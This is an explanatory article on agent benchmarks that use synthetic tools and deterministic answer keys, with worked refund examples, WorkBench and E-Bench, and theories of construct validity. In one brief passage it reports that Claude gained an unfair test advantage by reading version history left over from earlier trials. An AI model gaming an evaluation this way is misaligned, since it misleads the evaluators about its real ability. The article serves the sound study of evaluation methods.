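# Synthetic Tools and Deterministic Answers in Agent Benchmarks: What the Scores Measure

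## How a synthetic tool task is built and scored

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. An *agent*, in this literature, is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes or runs out of steps. A *tool* is a function that lets the model reach something outside its own text, such as a mailbox or a booking system. A *tool call* is the text in which the model names the function and supplies its arguments. The model cannot execute the call itself, so a program called the *harness* presents the tools, executes the calls, returns the results and decides when the episode ends.

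Many agent benchmarks replace real tools, such as mailboxes and booking systems, with imitations known as *synthetic tools*. The benchmark builders fill these with made-up records and work out in advance what the records should look like after an agent completes the task correctly.

### One refund, from request to verdict

In an invented example, a shop's database holds an order for 80.00, and the shop's rules set a return fee of 15 per cent. A customer writes that she has returned the goods and wants her money back. The agent has three tools: one fetches an order by its number, one does arithmetic, and one records a refund.

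The harness gives the model the customer's message, the shop's rules and a description of each tool. The model calls a tool to fetch the order, and the harness runs the call and returns the row with the price. The model sends 80.00 × 0.15 to the calculator, gets 12.00, and subtracts it from the price, which leaves 68.00. It calls the refund tool with that amount, the tool writes a new row, and the model tells the customer that 68.00 is on its way. This last message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the episode.

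The *environment state* is everything stored in the simulated shop at a given moment. At the start, it is one order and no refunds. At the end, it should be the same order and one refund of 68.00. The builder worked out this end state beforehand, calculating the refund as 80.00 × (1 − 0.15). This is the *answer key*, which papers also call the gold or the reference. The *checker*, a short piece of code, compares what the agent did with the key and returns pass or fail. Because a rule determines the key and code applies it, the same episode always gets the same result. Such a key is called a *deterministic ground truth*.

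Terminology varies between sources. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls the checker a "grader", one attempt a "trial", the full record of the attempt the "transcript" and the final state the "outcome". A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them. The score measures the model and its agent harness together.

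*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment in a standard mathematical form, as a partially observable Markov decision process ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. In the shop, S is the set of all possible database contents, and A is the set of calls and messages open to the agent. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. For a refund tool that always writes the same row, a single next state has probability 1. Ω is the set of things the agent can observe, and O determines which of them it sees after each action. Here it sees the row it asked for and never the whole database. R is the reward, which in a test amounts to the checker's verdict at the end. γ discounts later rewards and matters more for training than for a one-off test.

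The agent is then a policy π(a | h), which gives the probability of each next action a given the history h of what the agent has done and seen. The refund is a tool task because it is only partially observable to the agent, since the price is in the database and not in the customer's message. If the tools are deterministic, any difference between two runs of the same task comes from the model, which is why testers run each task several times.

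### Which parts are synthetic

A test's data, tools, requests, user and faults can each be synthetic or real. The agents in *BekchiAI* (2026), a system for measuring and controlling agents, query a small made-up database of customers, products and orders, but their web tool serves an offline copy of real web pages and returns a not-found error for any other address.

Most builders write tools as program code over a database, so that a fully booked flight stays fully booked however often the agent asks. Others have a language model simulate the tool by reading its description and a note of the current state, then writing the reply a real service would have given. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *SynthTools* that code is deterministic but restricts how complex the tools can be, while a model can imitate richer tools but loses deterministic execution. They tested their simulator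 on 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as code, and it matched the true result in 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order of internal steps, such as whether a tool checks the login before or after the arguments.

Requests can come from real users, from people who write them for the test, or from a model. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method that starts with a sequence of tools, then creates a user instruction, database records and arguments that make that sequence necessary. In the refund case, the customer writes once and never replies, but some tests, including τ-bench, have a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays a customer and answers questions.

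Builders can also test an agent through *fault injection*, which *SSCBench* (2026) describes as introducing a controlled error at a tool call and observing what follows. The shop's order tool might time out, or return 800.00 instead of 80.00, while everything else can stay real. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses a program called MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The program reads each call, chooses a fault from a seeded random schedule and writes a log entry. To inject a content fault, it forwards the call to the real server and then alters the reply. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs the agent once with its real tools and records every response, then replays those responses in a second run, with one of 12 kinds of fault inserted. When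 the agent departs from its earlier path, its later calls go to the live tools.

An agent does not always encounter the fault planted in its task. In the experiments of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts fired in 99% of the trials where they were planted, and corrupted values in 97%. The missing-tool fault fired in only 71% and the changed-format fault in only 74%, although the experimenters had attached both to tools on the task's correct path. They dropped the trials in which no fault fired, which left 1,694 of 1,920.

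### What the checker compares

A checker can compare the agent's calls with a list of correct calls. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports one such rule in a compendium of metrics. A response is correct if the task needed no call and the agent made none, or if the task needed a call and every tool and parameter matched the ground truth. Variants give partial scores, such as the average fraction of fully correct calls.

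A checker can instead ignore the calls and compare the final database with a target. *A Matter of TASTE* calls this final-state evaluation and uses as its target the state that a correct sequence of calls produces. The builder still needs a correct sequence to obtain the target, but the agent may reach it with a different one.

The checker can instead look at what the agent reports, which suits tasks that only retrieve information. A text comparison needs a rule for whether "68", "68.00" and "sixty-eight" count as the same answer.

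The three comparisons can give different results for the same episode. Suppose that, in the invented shop, the call comparison passes only if the agent makes exactly the planned calls, and the database comparison covers every table.

| What the agent did | Calls | Final database | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the planned calls, recorded and reported 68.00 | pass | pass | pass |
| Fetched a wrong order by mistake, then the right one, then recorded and reported 68.00 | fail | pass | pass |
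| Told the customer 68.00 was on its way and recorded nothing | fail | fail | pass |
| Made the planned calls, recorded 68.00 and reported 80.00 | pass | pass | fail |
| Recorded 68.00, added a 12.00 voucher nobody asked for, and reported 68.00 | fail | fail | pass |

Builders often combine several kinds of grader in one task. In an illustrative refund task from Anthropic's guide, one grader checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. A transcript check limits the conversation to ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. Anthropic generally advises against checking that calls follow a fixed order, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designer didn't anticipate.

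*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, sorts benchmarks by whether the checker inspects an answer, an artifact such as a program or a prediction file, the environment state, or a whole workflow. It classifies WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, as one that checks the environment state using a rule, with no model as judge.

### WorkBench

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases: 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 500 website visits, 200 customer records and 300 project tasks. The agent has 26 tools, each a function that reads or writes one of these databases. The prompt fixes the date at 30 November 2023, so "tomorrow" and "last week" always mean the same days. Some tools have limits stated in their descriptions. For example, the calendar search returns at most five events, so an agent that has to cancel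 all future meetings with a colleague must search again after deleting the ones it found.

The researchers wrote 69 task templates by hand and generated ten tasks from each, for 690 in all. In one calendar template, the agent has to cancel the next meeting with a named person, and a program fills in the name. Each template has three wordings and comes with a function, called the outcome template, that produces the answer key by computing the correct change to the databases. In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to check whether page views fell by more than 10% in the past week. If they did, it should book a half-hour meeting with a colleague at the earliest free time tomorrow. Otherwise, it should send that colleague a reassuring email. The outcome template needs a few lines of code with full access to the data, while the agent has to combine the analytics, calendar and email tools.

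After the episode, the checker compares all five databases with the key, and the agent passes if they match, whatever calls it made. In the paper's example, an agent tries to create a task on a board called "Front End". The tool returns a message that no such board exists but "Front end" does, and the agent repeats the call with the right spelling. The agent passes because its final state is correct, although a checker that compared calls would have failed it for the extra one. In 122 of the 690 tasks, the correct outcome is no change to the databases. For instance, the user asks for a catch-up meeting only if there has been none in the past week, and there has been one.

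Styles and colleagues report accuracy and side effects. Accuracy is the share of tasks whose final state matches the key. A side effect is any change to the databases that does not match the key, such as deleting the wrong meeting, so an agent that fails without changing anything has no side effects. GPT-4, the best of the five models in 2024, reached 43% accuracy. It was correct on 75% of the tasks that needed no action and 36% of the rest.

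Part of that result came from the harness. It used ReAct, in which the model writes the keyword ACTION followed by the tool's name and arguments, and the harness parses the text. GPT-4's most common error was breaking this format. When the researchers let the model try up to five more times after a format error, its accuracy rose to 49%. They also note that a real inbox may hold tens of thousands of emails, many of them spam or very long, so their first results may overestimate what agents can do.

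Two years later, *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89% and took an unintended harmful action on 2.5% of tasks, compared with 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024. The two tests were not quite the same, because Styles ran all 24 models in the 2026 study in a single harness that uses their built-in format for tool calls, and corrected faults in the scoring, answer keys and prompts. Better models must still account for most of the rise from GPT-4's 43% to 89%, but some of it may come from these changes.

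### E-Bench

In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) call their benchmark "fully synthetic". A language model did much of the building that people did by hand for WorkBench. The benchmark imitates three products of the Chinese company Tencent, where several of the researchers work: the game *Honor of Kings*, the streaming service *QQ Music* and the office platform *Tencent Meeting*. The three databases have 41 tables and 76,317 rows in total.

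The researchers drew up a graph of the dependencies between tables and had a language model fill the tables in an order that followed it. For example, a song needs an album and an album needs an artist, so the model added artists first, then albums, then songs. The model could add records only through an insertion tool, and the database rejected any record that referred to something nonexistent. Scripts then fixed inconsistent values, such as dates in the wrong order or totals that did not add up. The researchers gave the agent between 25 and 33 tools for each database, with names and functions like those of the product (search songs, book a room), and checked the tools with unit tests.

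Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, created the tasks using privileges that the tested agents lack. It could query the whole database and run code on a temporary copy. In that copy, it inspected the data, chose targets, made the changes and summarised them as a user's request. The difference between the database before and after the changes became the answer key. A rewriting step then replaced values that the model had learned from the database with the rule behind them, so the request refers to the unavailable songs among a user's favourites instead of listing them.

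The answer key began as a record of what a model did. Three validators (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1) then attempted each task with the same full access, and the researchers kept the task only if at least two of them reproduced consistent changes. One validator had also written the tasks, so every accepted task has the agreement of at least one other model. GPT-5.5 is also among the models tested, and a task it could not reproduce needed both of the other validators to be accepted. The researchers also removed tasks that a weak model solved easily, leaving 323.

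The tested agent sees the request and the product's tools but cannot view the database directly. A task requires between 3 and 221 row-level changes, 24.9 on average. Passing requires an exact match, and there is no partial credit. In a task from the *Honor of Kings* set, the user asks the agent to star a certain friend and delete several inactive friends. The model Hy3 first recorded the star in the wrong one of two similar fields. It then identified the error and filled in the correct field, but never cleared the first entry. The run passed 7 of 8 checks and failed because of the leftover entry.

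Each model attempts each task three times, starting from a fresh copy of the database each time. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 87.6% of tasks, and all three on 58.8%. If it had the same 73.8% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all three attempts on about 40% of tasks (0.738³). The observed figure is higher because the model passes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

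Zheng and colleagues also tested a variant, E-Bench-Code, in which the agent may write Python that calls the product's tools, so a short loop can replace dozens of separate calls. The rest of the set-up, including the tasks and answer keys, stayed the same. Tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9 on average, and all 11 models in the main comparison improved. The order of the leaderboard also changed, as Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1% and overtook Kimi-K3.

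### Why builders choose this form

An agent that makes mistakes in a live system can do damage. On WorkBench, GPT-4 sent emails to the wrong people, but nobody received them because it was working in a sandbox. Benchmarks such as AgentHarm, which deliberately ask agents to do harmful things, have even more reason to avoid real services. Simulation also protects privacy, since a real mailbox would contain messages from people who never agreed to be in a benchmark. Li and colleagues give safety, privacy and cost as the main reasons for using simulation.

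Real services are also awkward to test against. Castellani and colleagues list access keys, usage quotas, rate limits and interfaces that change or disappear. WorkBench avoids real services such as Gmail because they require a login and change over time. A local database saves money and lets every trial start from an identical state, so that earlier trials don't affect the score. Anthropic reports that in some of its internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier trials.

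To build a synthetic task, someone has to write the instructions, set up the records, derive the correct calls and verify that the target state is reachable. Builders automate to reduce this labour. The SynthTools pipeline produced 73,883 validated tools and 79,925 tasks, mainly for training.

The builders know the answers because they put the records in the database themselves. The right reply to "book the cheapest flight on Friday" changes hourly at a real airline, but stays the same in a database that the tester controls. Zheng and colleagues stress that made-up records also prevent a model from relying on memory. A model may already know public facts and familiar interfaces from its training data, but it cannot have memorised the play counts of a user who does not exist, as long as nobody publishes the data. They have kept their environments and tasks private for that reason.

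Builders can also adjust a task's difficulty. *A Matter of TASTE* does this by making the simulated user vaguer and less cooperative and by adding decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the desired route. When faults are injected, a single number can control the difficulty. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a fault intensity λ, between 0 and 0.5, that applies at each eligible tool step. If faults occur independently, a task with n such steps has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.1, that is about 41% for five steps and 10% for one. The fault schedule depends on a fixed seed, and the experimenters use the same set of seeds for every method they compare.

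## What construct validity means for an agent score

GPT-4 completed 43% of WorkBench's 690 tasks using one harness. Readers usually draw a broader conclusion from such a score, for instance that GPT-4 was bad at office work. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly and they have to infer it from test answers. They call the inferred quality a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. For agents, the construct may be "tool use", "reliability" or "software engineering capability".

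### Four accounts of validity

The term "construct validity" came out of a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They wrote that construct validation is for cases where no single outcome and no list of tasks fully defines the quality being tested. They distinguished these from two other kinds of case. In the first, the tester only wants to predict an outcome. For example, a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. In the second, the tester can define the whole range of relevant tasks and sample from it.

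Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The coefficient needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the tester has to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates at all with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation.

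A set of connected laws about anxiety, which Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network*, supports the reading. Some of the laws must involve observable things. A small network for tool use might predict that a capable agent does about as well when the tools have new names, does worse when their descriptions are missing, and also scores well on other tool tests. If the predictions keep failing, Cronbach and Meehl say the tester has to give up the claim rather than rationalize the results.

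Two of their methods suit agents well. One is to watch how people work through the test. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores may reflect their reading rather than their mathematics. Styles and colleagues did the equivalent for agents when they examined GPT-4's errors on WorkBench and found that the most common was breaking the required format. The other method is to check what coaching improves. A test still measures something relevant if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. The same question arises whenever a developer trains a model in environments that resemble a benchmark.

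Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in a 1989 handbook chapter that all validity is construct validity, and named two main threats to it. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the construct. A refund benchmark in which customers never lie has this problem if its builder claims it measures refund handling in general. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. The format errors on WorkBench lowered GPT-4's score in this way. Irrelevant factors can also raise a score, as when Claude read a version history left over from earlier trials. Messick also argued that judging a test's validity includes considering the consequences of using it.

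Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a much narrower definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a test's validity doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it, and correlations are only evidence of validity. If two separate attributes correlated perfectly in a population, a network of correlations would not show which one the test measures.

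Michael Kane (2006, 2013) starts from what the tester wants to say or do with the score. The tester writes down each inference that leads from the performance to the conclusion, states its assumptions, and gathers evidence for the doubtful ones. Kane's usual chain of inferences has four steps, though a modest claim needs only some of them. Scoring turns a performance into a number, generalisation extends the number to similar tasks the tester could have set, extrapolation extends it to performance outside the test, and the last step is a decision based on it.

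These accounts disagree about cases that could easily come up with agents. Suppose a refund benchmark reliably predicts which agents do well in real shops, but only because larger models do better at both. Kane would accept the score as a basis for choosing an agent, as long as the prediction holds up. Borsboom and colleagues would deny that predicting well makes the score a valid measure of refund handling, because prediction alone does not show what causes the scores. Cronbach and Meehl would want results that separate refund handling from model size. Messick would also ask what happens once shops rely on the score, such as whether developers start to train for it.

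The causal test is hard to apply to people but easier to apply to models, because an experimenter can copy a model, train the copy to ignore the shop's fee rules, and run both on the same tasks. If their scores are equal, the benchmark does not measure whether agents follow those rules. Few builders have published such tests or a theory of tool use, so Kane's approach is the most practical for existing benchmarks. It needs only a clear statement of what someone concludes from the score.

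### Reliability, prediction and external validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If a faulty harness dropped the decimals from every refund, an agent would fail the same tasks in every run. Its score would be highly reliable, but the failures would come from the harness. Reliability is necessary for construct validity but not sufficient, and researchers often confuse the two, according to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019). More agreement between tasks isn't always better. Two hundred nearly identical refund tasks would give very consistent results but cover little of what shops do. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that high internal consistency may also lower validity in tests of people.

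*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later or outside result. A test can have it even when no one has explained what the test measures, as with the block test. A successful forecast is evidence of construct validity when a theory of the construct predicts it and rival explanations do not.

*External validity* concerns whether a finding holds for other tasks, people and settings. A finding can lack it even when the measurements are correct. For example, an extra instruction might halve the number of wrong refunds in a synthetic shop but have no effect in a real one, even though the experimenter counted accurately in both.

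A lifelike setting does not guarantee external validity. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article about laboratory research on aggression, argues that the meaning people give to the laboratory and to their own actions matters more than how ordinary the setting looks. Whether a result generalises is an empirical question. Plausible customer names and long product lists may help an agent benchmark's results generalise, but someone still has to compare those results with results from real use.

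### Six claims from one refund test

Suppose the builder of the invented shop writes 200 refund tasks. In 140 of them the return is straightforward, and in the other 60 the customer disputes the shop's records. Agents A and B each attempt every task once in the same harness.

| | Straightforward | Disputed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 126 of 140 (90%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
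| Agent B | 104 of 140 (74%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

People could draw at least six conclusions from such a test. Under Kane's approach, each conclusion needs a premise that the pass marks alone do not provide.

| Claim | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| A failure occurs: A refunded 80.00 when 68.00 was due. | The answer key is right, the agent had the information it needed, and the harness executed its calls correctly. |
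| A change to the agent alters its score. | Nothing else changed, and the difference is larger than reruns of the same agent would produce. |
| A beats B on this test. | Both worked under the same conditions, and A's lead is too large to be chance. |
| A handles this kind of task. | The tasks represent the kind fairly, nothing irrelevant drives the score, and the pass rate is high enough to count as handling it. |
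| A also beats B in real shops. | The differences between the test and real shops do not favour B enough to reverse the order. |
| A succeeds with about 75% of refunds in real shops. | Real refunds are as hard overall as the test's, and real shops judge success as the checker does. |

One sound transcript is enough to show that a failure occurs, even if the shop is entirely artificial, because showing this doesn't require knowing how often the failure happens elsewhere.

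To show that a change matters, the builder might add an instruction to read the fee rule before issuing a refund, then rerun the same agent on the same tasks. Zheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison with E-Bench-Code, so its higher scores are good evidence that calling the tools from Python helped on those tasks.

Only the tasks on which A and B get different results help show which agent is better. Suppose A alone passes 24 tasks and B alone passes 10. If both agents had the same chance of success on every task, each of these 34 results would be equally likely to favour either agent, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The split is therefore fairly good evidence that A is better on these 200 tasks in this harness. A different harness might change the order, as the switch to E-Bench-Code did.

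To say that A handles refunds, the builder must generalise from the 200 tasks to others of the same kind. If the builder made the tasks by filling in ten templates, we may learn little more from them than from ten tasks. The same caution applies to WorkBench, which also used templates. Messick's two threats also arise here. The overall 75% does not show A's weakness on disputed returns, and it depends on the builder's choice to include more than twice as many straightforward returns as disputed ones.

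That choice can also affect the ranking. Suppose 60% of returns in a real shop are disputed, and each agent's success rate on each type of return is the same as in the test.

A: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60

B: 0.4 × 0.743 + 0.6 × 0.533 ≈ 0.62

B is now slightly ahead, and A's success rate has fallen from 75% to 60%, although neither agent has become better or worse at either type of return. A shop that knows its own mix of return types can correct for this by weighting the results by type. This weighting cannot correct for differences within a type, such as longer messages or missing records.

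A benchmark can rank agents correctly even if its success rates are wrong. If every agent did 20 percentage points worse in real shops than on the benchmark, the order would stay the same. Researchers can check the order by computing a rank correlation between benchmark scores and results on real work, but a high correlation would not show that the success rates are accurate. It also would not show that the benchmark measures refund handling, because something else, such as model size, might produce the same order on both the benchmark and real work.

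An accurate success rate is not enough to decide whether a shop should use the agent. The owner also needs to know how much harm the errors would do and whether staff would catch them. A failure rate that would be intolerable if the agent deleted customers' accounts may be acceptable if it refunds 12.00 too much instead.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Not every artificial test needs to resemble the outside world. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued this in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), a reply to critics who dismissed laboratory studies because their participants or settings were unrepresentative. His argument runs roughly as follows:

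1. The criticism assumes that the experimenter wants to generalise from the laboratory result to life outside.
2. Experimenters often have a different aim, which is to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory.
3. If the prediction fails under those conditions, the theory is in trouble, however unusual the conditions are.
4. Other experimenters want to show that something can happen, and one clear case is enough for that, even if it rarely happens elsewhere.
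5. When researchers do generalise, artificial conditions can sometimes strengthen the case, for instance if an effect appears even where the conditions should work against it.
6. Low external validity is therefore a fault only when the conclusion depends on a resemblance to the outside world.

One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. According to a theory of the time, infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, even when the wire one supplied the milk. No wild monkey grows up with such a choice, but the result contradicted the theory's prediction. Researchers can apply the better understanding of attachment beyond the laboratory, but not the amount of time the monkeys spent clinging to cloth.

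Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) similarly argued in *Beyond External Validity* that external validity matters less than other forms of validity when consumer research aims to test a theory. An experiment on whether agents recover from tool faults still needs a score that measures recovery, however artificial the faults. Even a study with low external validity should replicate in other controlled laboratories, as the psychology blog Psych Your Mind (2013) points out in a post on Mook's article.

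A benchmark builder can use Mook's defence in several situations. A test in which an agent deletes the wrong record shows that the agent can make that mistake. A builder can also test a hypothesis, such as that agents fail long tasks because they lose track of earlier results. If that is right, giving agents a written summary of those results should help, and a synthetic shop is a good place to test this.

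An artificial setting can make a failure more informative. If an agent cannot find a meeting in a calendar of 300 tidy events, it will probably struggle with a larger and messier one. This assumes that real calendars are harder in the respects that matter. Success with the tidy calendar is not similarly good evidence that the agent can handle a real one, and Styles and colleagues acknowledged this when they warned that real inboxes might be harder than theirs.

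The defence fails when the title or headline result makes a claim about the outside world. The 2024 WorkBench paper's title describes a benchmark "for Agents in a Realistic Workplace Setting". Readers may take "realistic" to mean that the results extend to actual workplaces, so the paper needs evidence about those workplaces. Similarly, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* needs to show that its injected faults resemble those of real servers. A paper titled "Refund handling in a simulated shop with fixed fees" would need less evidence, but it would still have to show that the score measured refund handling in that shop.

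The defence is also weaker for leaderboards. A test of a theory usually compares conditions that differ in one respect, while a leaderboard compares complete agents that differ in many. People use leaderboards to choose an agent for their own work, so they need the ranking to hold outside the benchmark. Mitchell (2012) lists Mook's argument among the usual replies to doubts about external validity. Another is to show in field studies that the same causal relations hold, which is closer to what leaderboard users need.

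### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of these practices, covers language-model benchmarks in general. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 for full analysis. The reviewers recorded how each article defined what it measured, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and how it supported its conclusions.

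Constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 28.5% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many used partly real tasks, including a benchmark in which agents carry out real people's shopping requests on a mock website. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, at least part of the scoring used exact matching, which requires a response to equal the stored answer.

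Just over half of the articles, 53.4%, offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed. The reviewers counted as evidence even a suggestion by the builders that their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84%, readers could not tell from the reported analysis whether one model's lead over another was larger than chance would produce.

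Claims about rankings and success rates in actual use need a comparison between a benchmark's results and those from a more realistic setting. About one in twenty of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues had such a comparison. Their reported figure of 31.2% is easy to misread, because the reviewers' detailed records show only 23 benchmarks with this comparison and 119 that counted as realistic in themselves.

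Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers for these figures reached moderate agreement, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and includes many question-and-answer tests with no tools. The percentages describe the research culture that agent benchmarks came from, and current agent benchmarks may differ.

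Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the construct, sample tasks deliberately, and check whether unrelated skills affect the score. They suggest allowing retries where a strict output format might hide an ability. Styles and colleagues had already allowed retries on WorkBench, where GPT-4 gained six points from them. That gain is a rough estimate of how much one irrelevant obstacle had lowered its score.

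*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in reports on their newest models. One had too little documentation to analyse its construct. Only two of the other eight had an explicit statement of what they were meant to measure, so the researchers had to infer the construct of the other six from their tasks. Seven reported a pass rate.

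Using real code repositories, as many of these benchmarks do, does not solve the problem. An agent that passes tests after changing existing code has shown some ability to implement changes, but not necessarily the ability to work out what users need, design a system or review a colleague's code. If the builders call the score "software engineering capability", those omissions are construct underrepresentation. Berndt and colleagues stress that they found potential threats to validity and did not show that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

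### Estimating construct validity from scores

Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate how much of a score's variation comes from the construct, instead of declaring a test valid or invalid. Their example was a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so if the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% comes from creativity. The share due to creativity therefore lies between 36% and 84%. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed this advice.

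Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to do something similar for language models. Kearns is also the second author of the review of 445 benchmarks. This work, a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from a standard tool of psychology called a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of its hidden capabilities. The entries in the table L, called *loadings*, show how strongly each capability is linked to each score. The term e covers anything specific to a single benchmark, such as confusing wording. If two refund tests measure the same capability, both should have high loadings on it, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. They use the term *discriminant validity* for the expectation that an unrelated test, such as a history quiz, should have a low loading on that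 capability.

Language models pose a problem that people do not. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a statistical program may find a "general ability" that is mostly size. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had reported a general factor of this kind, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores across 591 models. Kearns suspected that it stood in for size and added size to the equations:

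f = w log n + ε

The number of adjustable parameters in the model is n, the weights w determine how strongly each capability rises with size, and ε is the part of each capability that size does not explain. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. A score b then depends on a capability level θ as follows:

b = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

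The parameter c is the score a model gets by only guessing, which is 0.5 for a question with two options. The task's difficulty is β, and α determines how steeply scores rise around that point. Kearns calls the combination of the size term and the curve the *structured capabilities model*.

Kearns used a public leaderboard's scores for 4,395 freely available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

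In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left out the size term, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. These results suggest that the curve is mostly responsible for the dominant factor's disappearance, although Kearns concludes that including size reveals the factor to be an illusion.

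The size term helped on measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity. With the curve already included, adding size lowered the Akaike information criterion from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). The version without size did slightly better on measures of fit alone.

Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a new task. The test withheld one set of questions and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. It then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the withheld set to learn how capabilities relate to scores on that set, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for an existing method that does not separate out each benchmark's peculiarities. Predicting from model size alone gave an error of 3.561.

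The structured model did better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference between their averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single set, on working out when events happened, where both methods did badly. The experiment gives good reason to prefer either method to size alone, but little reason to choose between them.

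Kearns describes the resulting factors as valid capability estimates as far as these puzzles allow. The evidence for that is modest. The program found the factors without a prior theory, and Kearns interpreted them afterwards from the tasks with high loadings on them. Kearns also says the analysis cannot establish causes, so it would not satisfy Borsboom and colleagues. The questions were multiple-choice and quite contrived, and none required using a tool.

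The method could be useful for agents, but it needs far more data than agent researchers usually have. An earlier factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues used 34 tasks and only 29 language models, and its fit fell well below the usual standard. *WorkBench Revisited* tested 24 models on one benchmark. To separate refund handling from general tool use, researchers would need results from many agents on several tests of each skill and some tests of neither. They would also need to record the harness, since it can raise or lower an agent's scores across a whole set of tests, much as model size does in Kearns's data.

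## What a deterministic answer key guarantees

Builders often call a synthetic task deterministic, which can refer to four separate properties. In the refund example, it can mean that the order tool returns the same row whenever the agent looks up the same order, or that the checker gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same final database. It can also mean that the key, 68.00, is the amount the shop actually owes the customer, or that the agent issues the same refund on every attempt.

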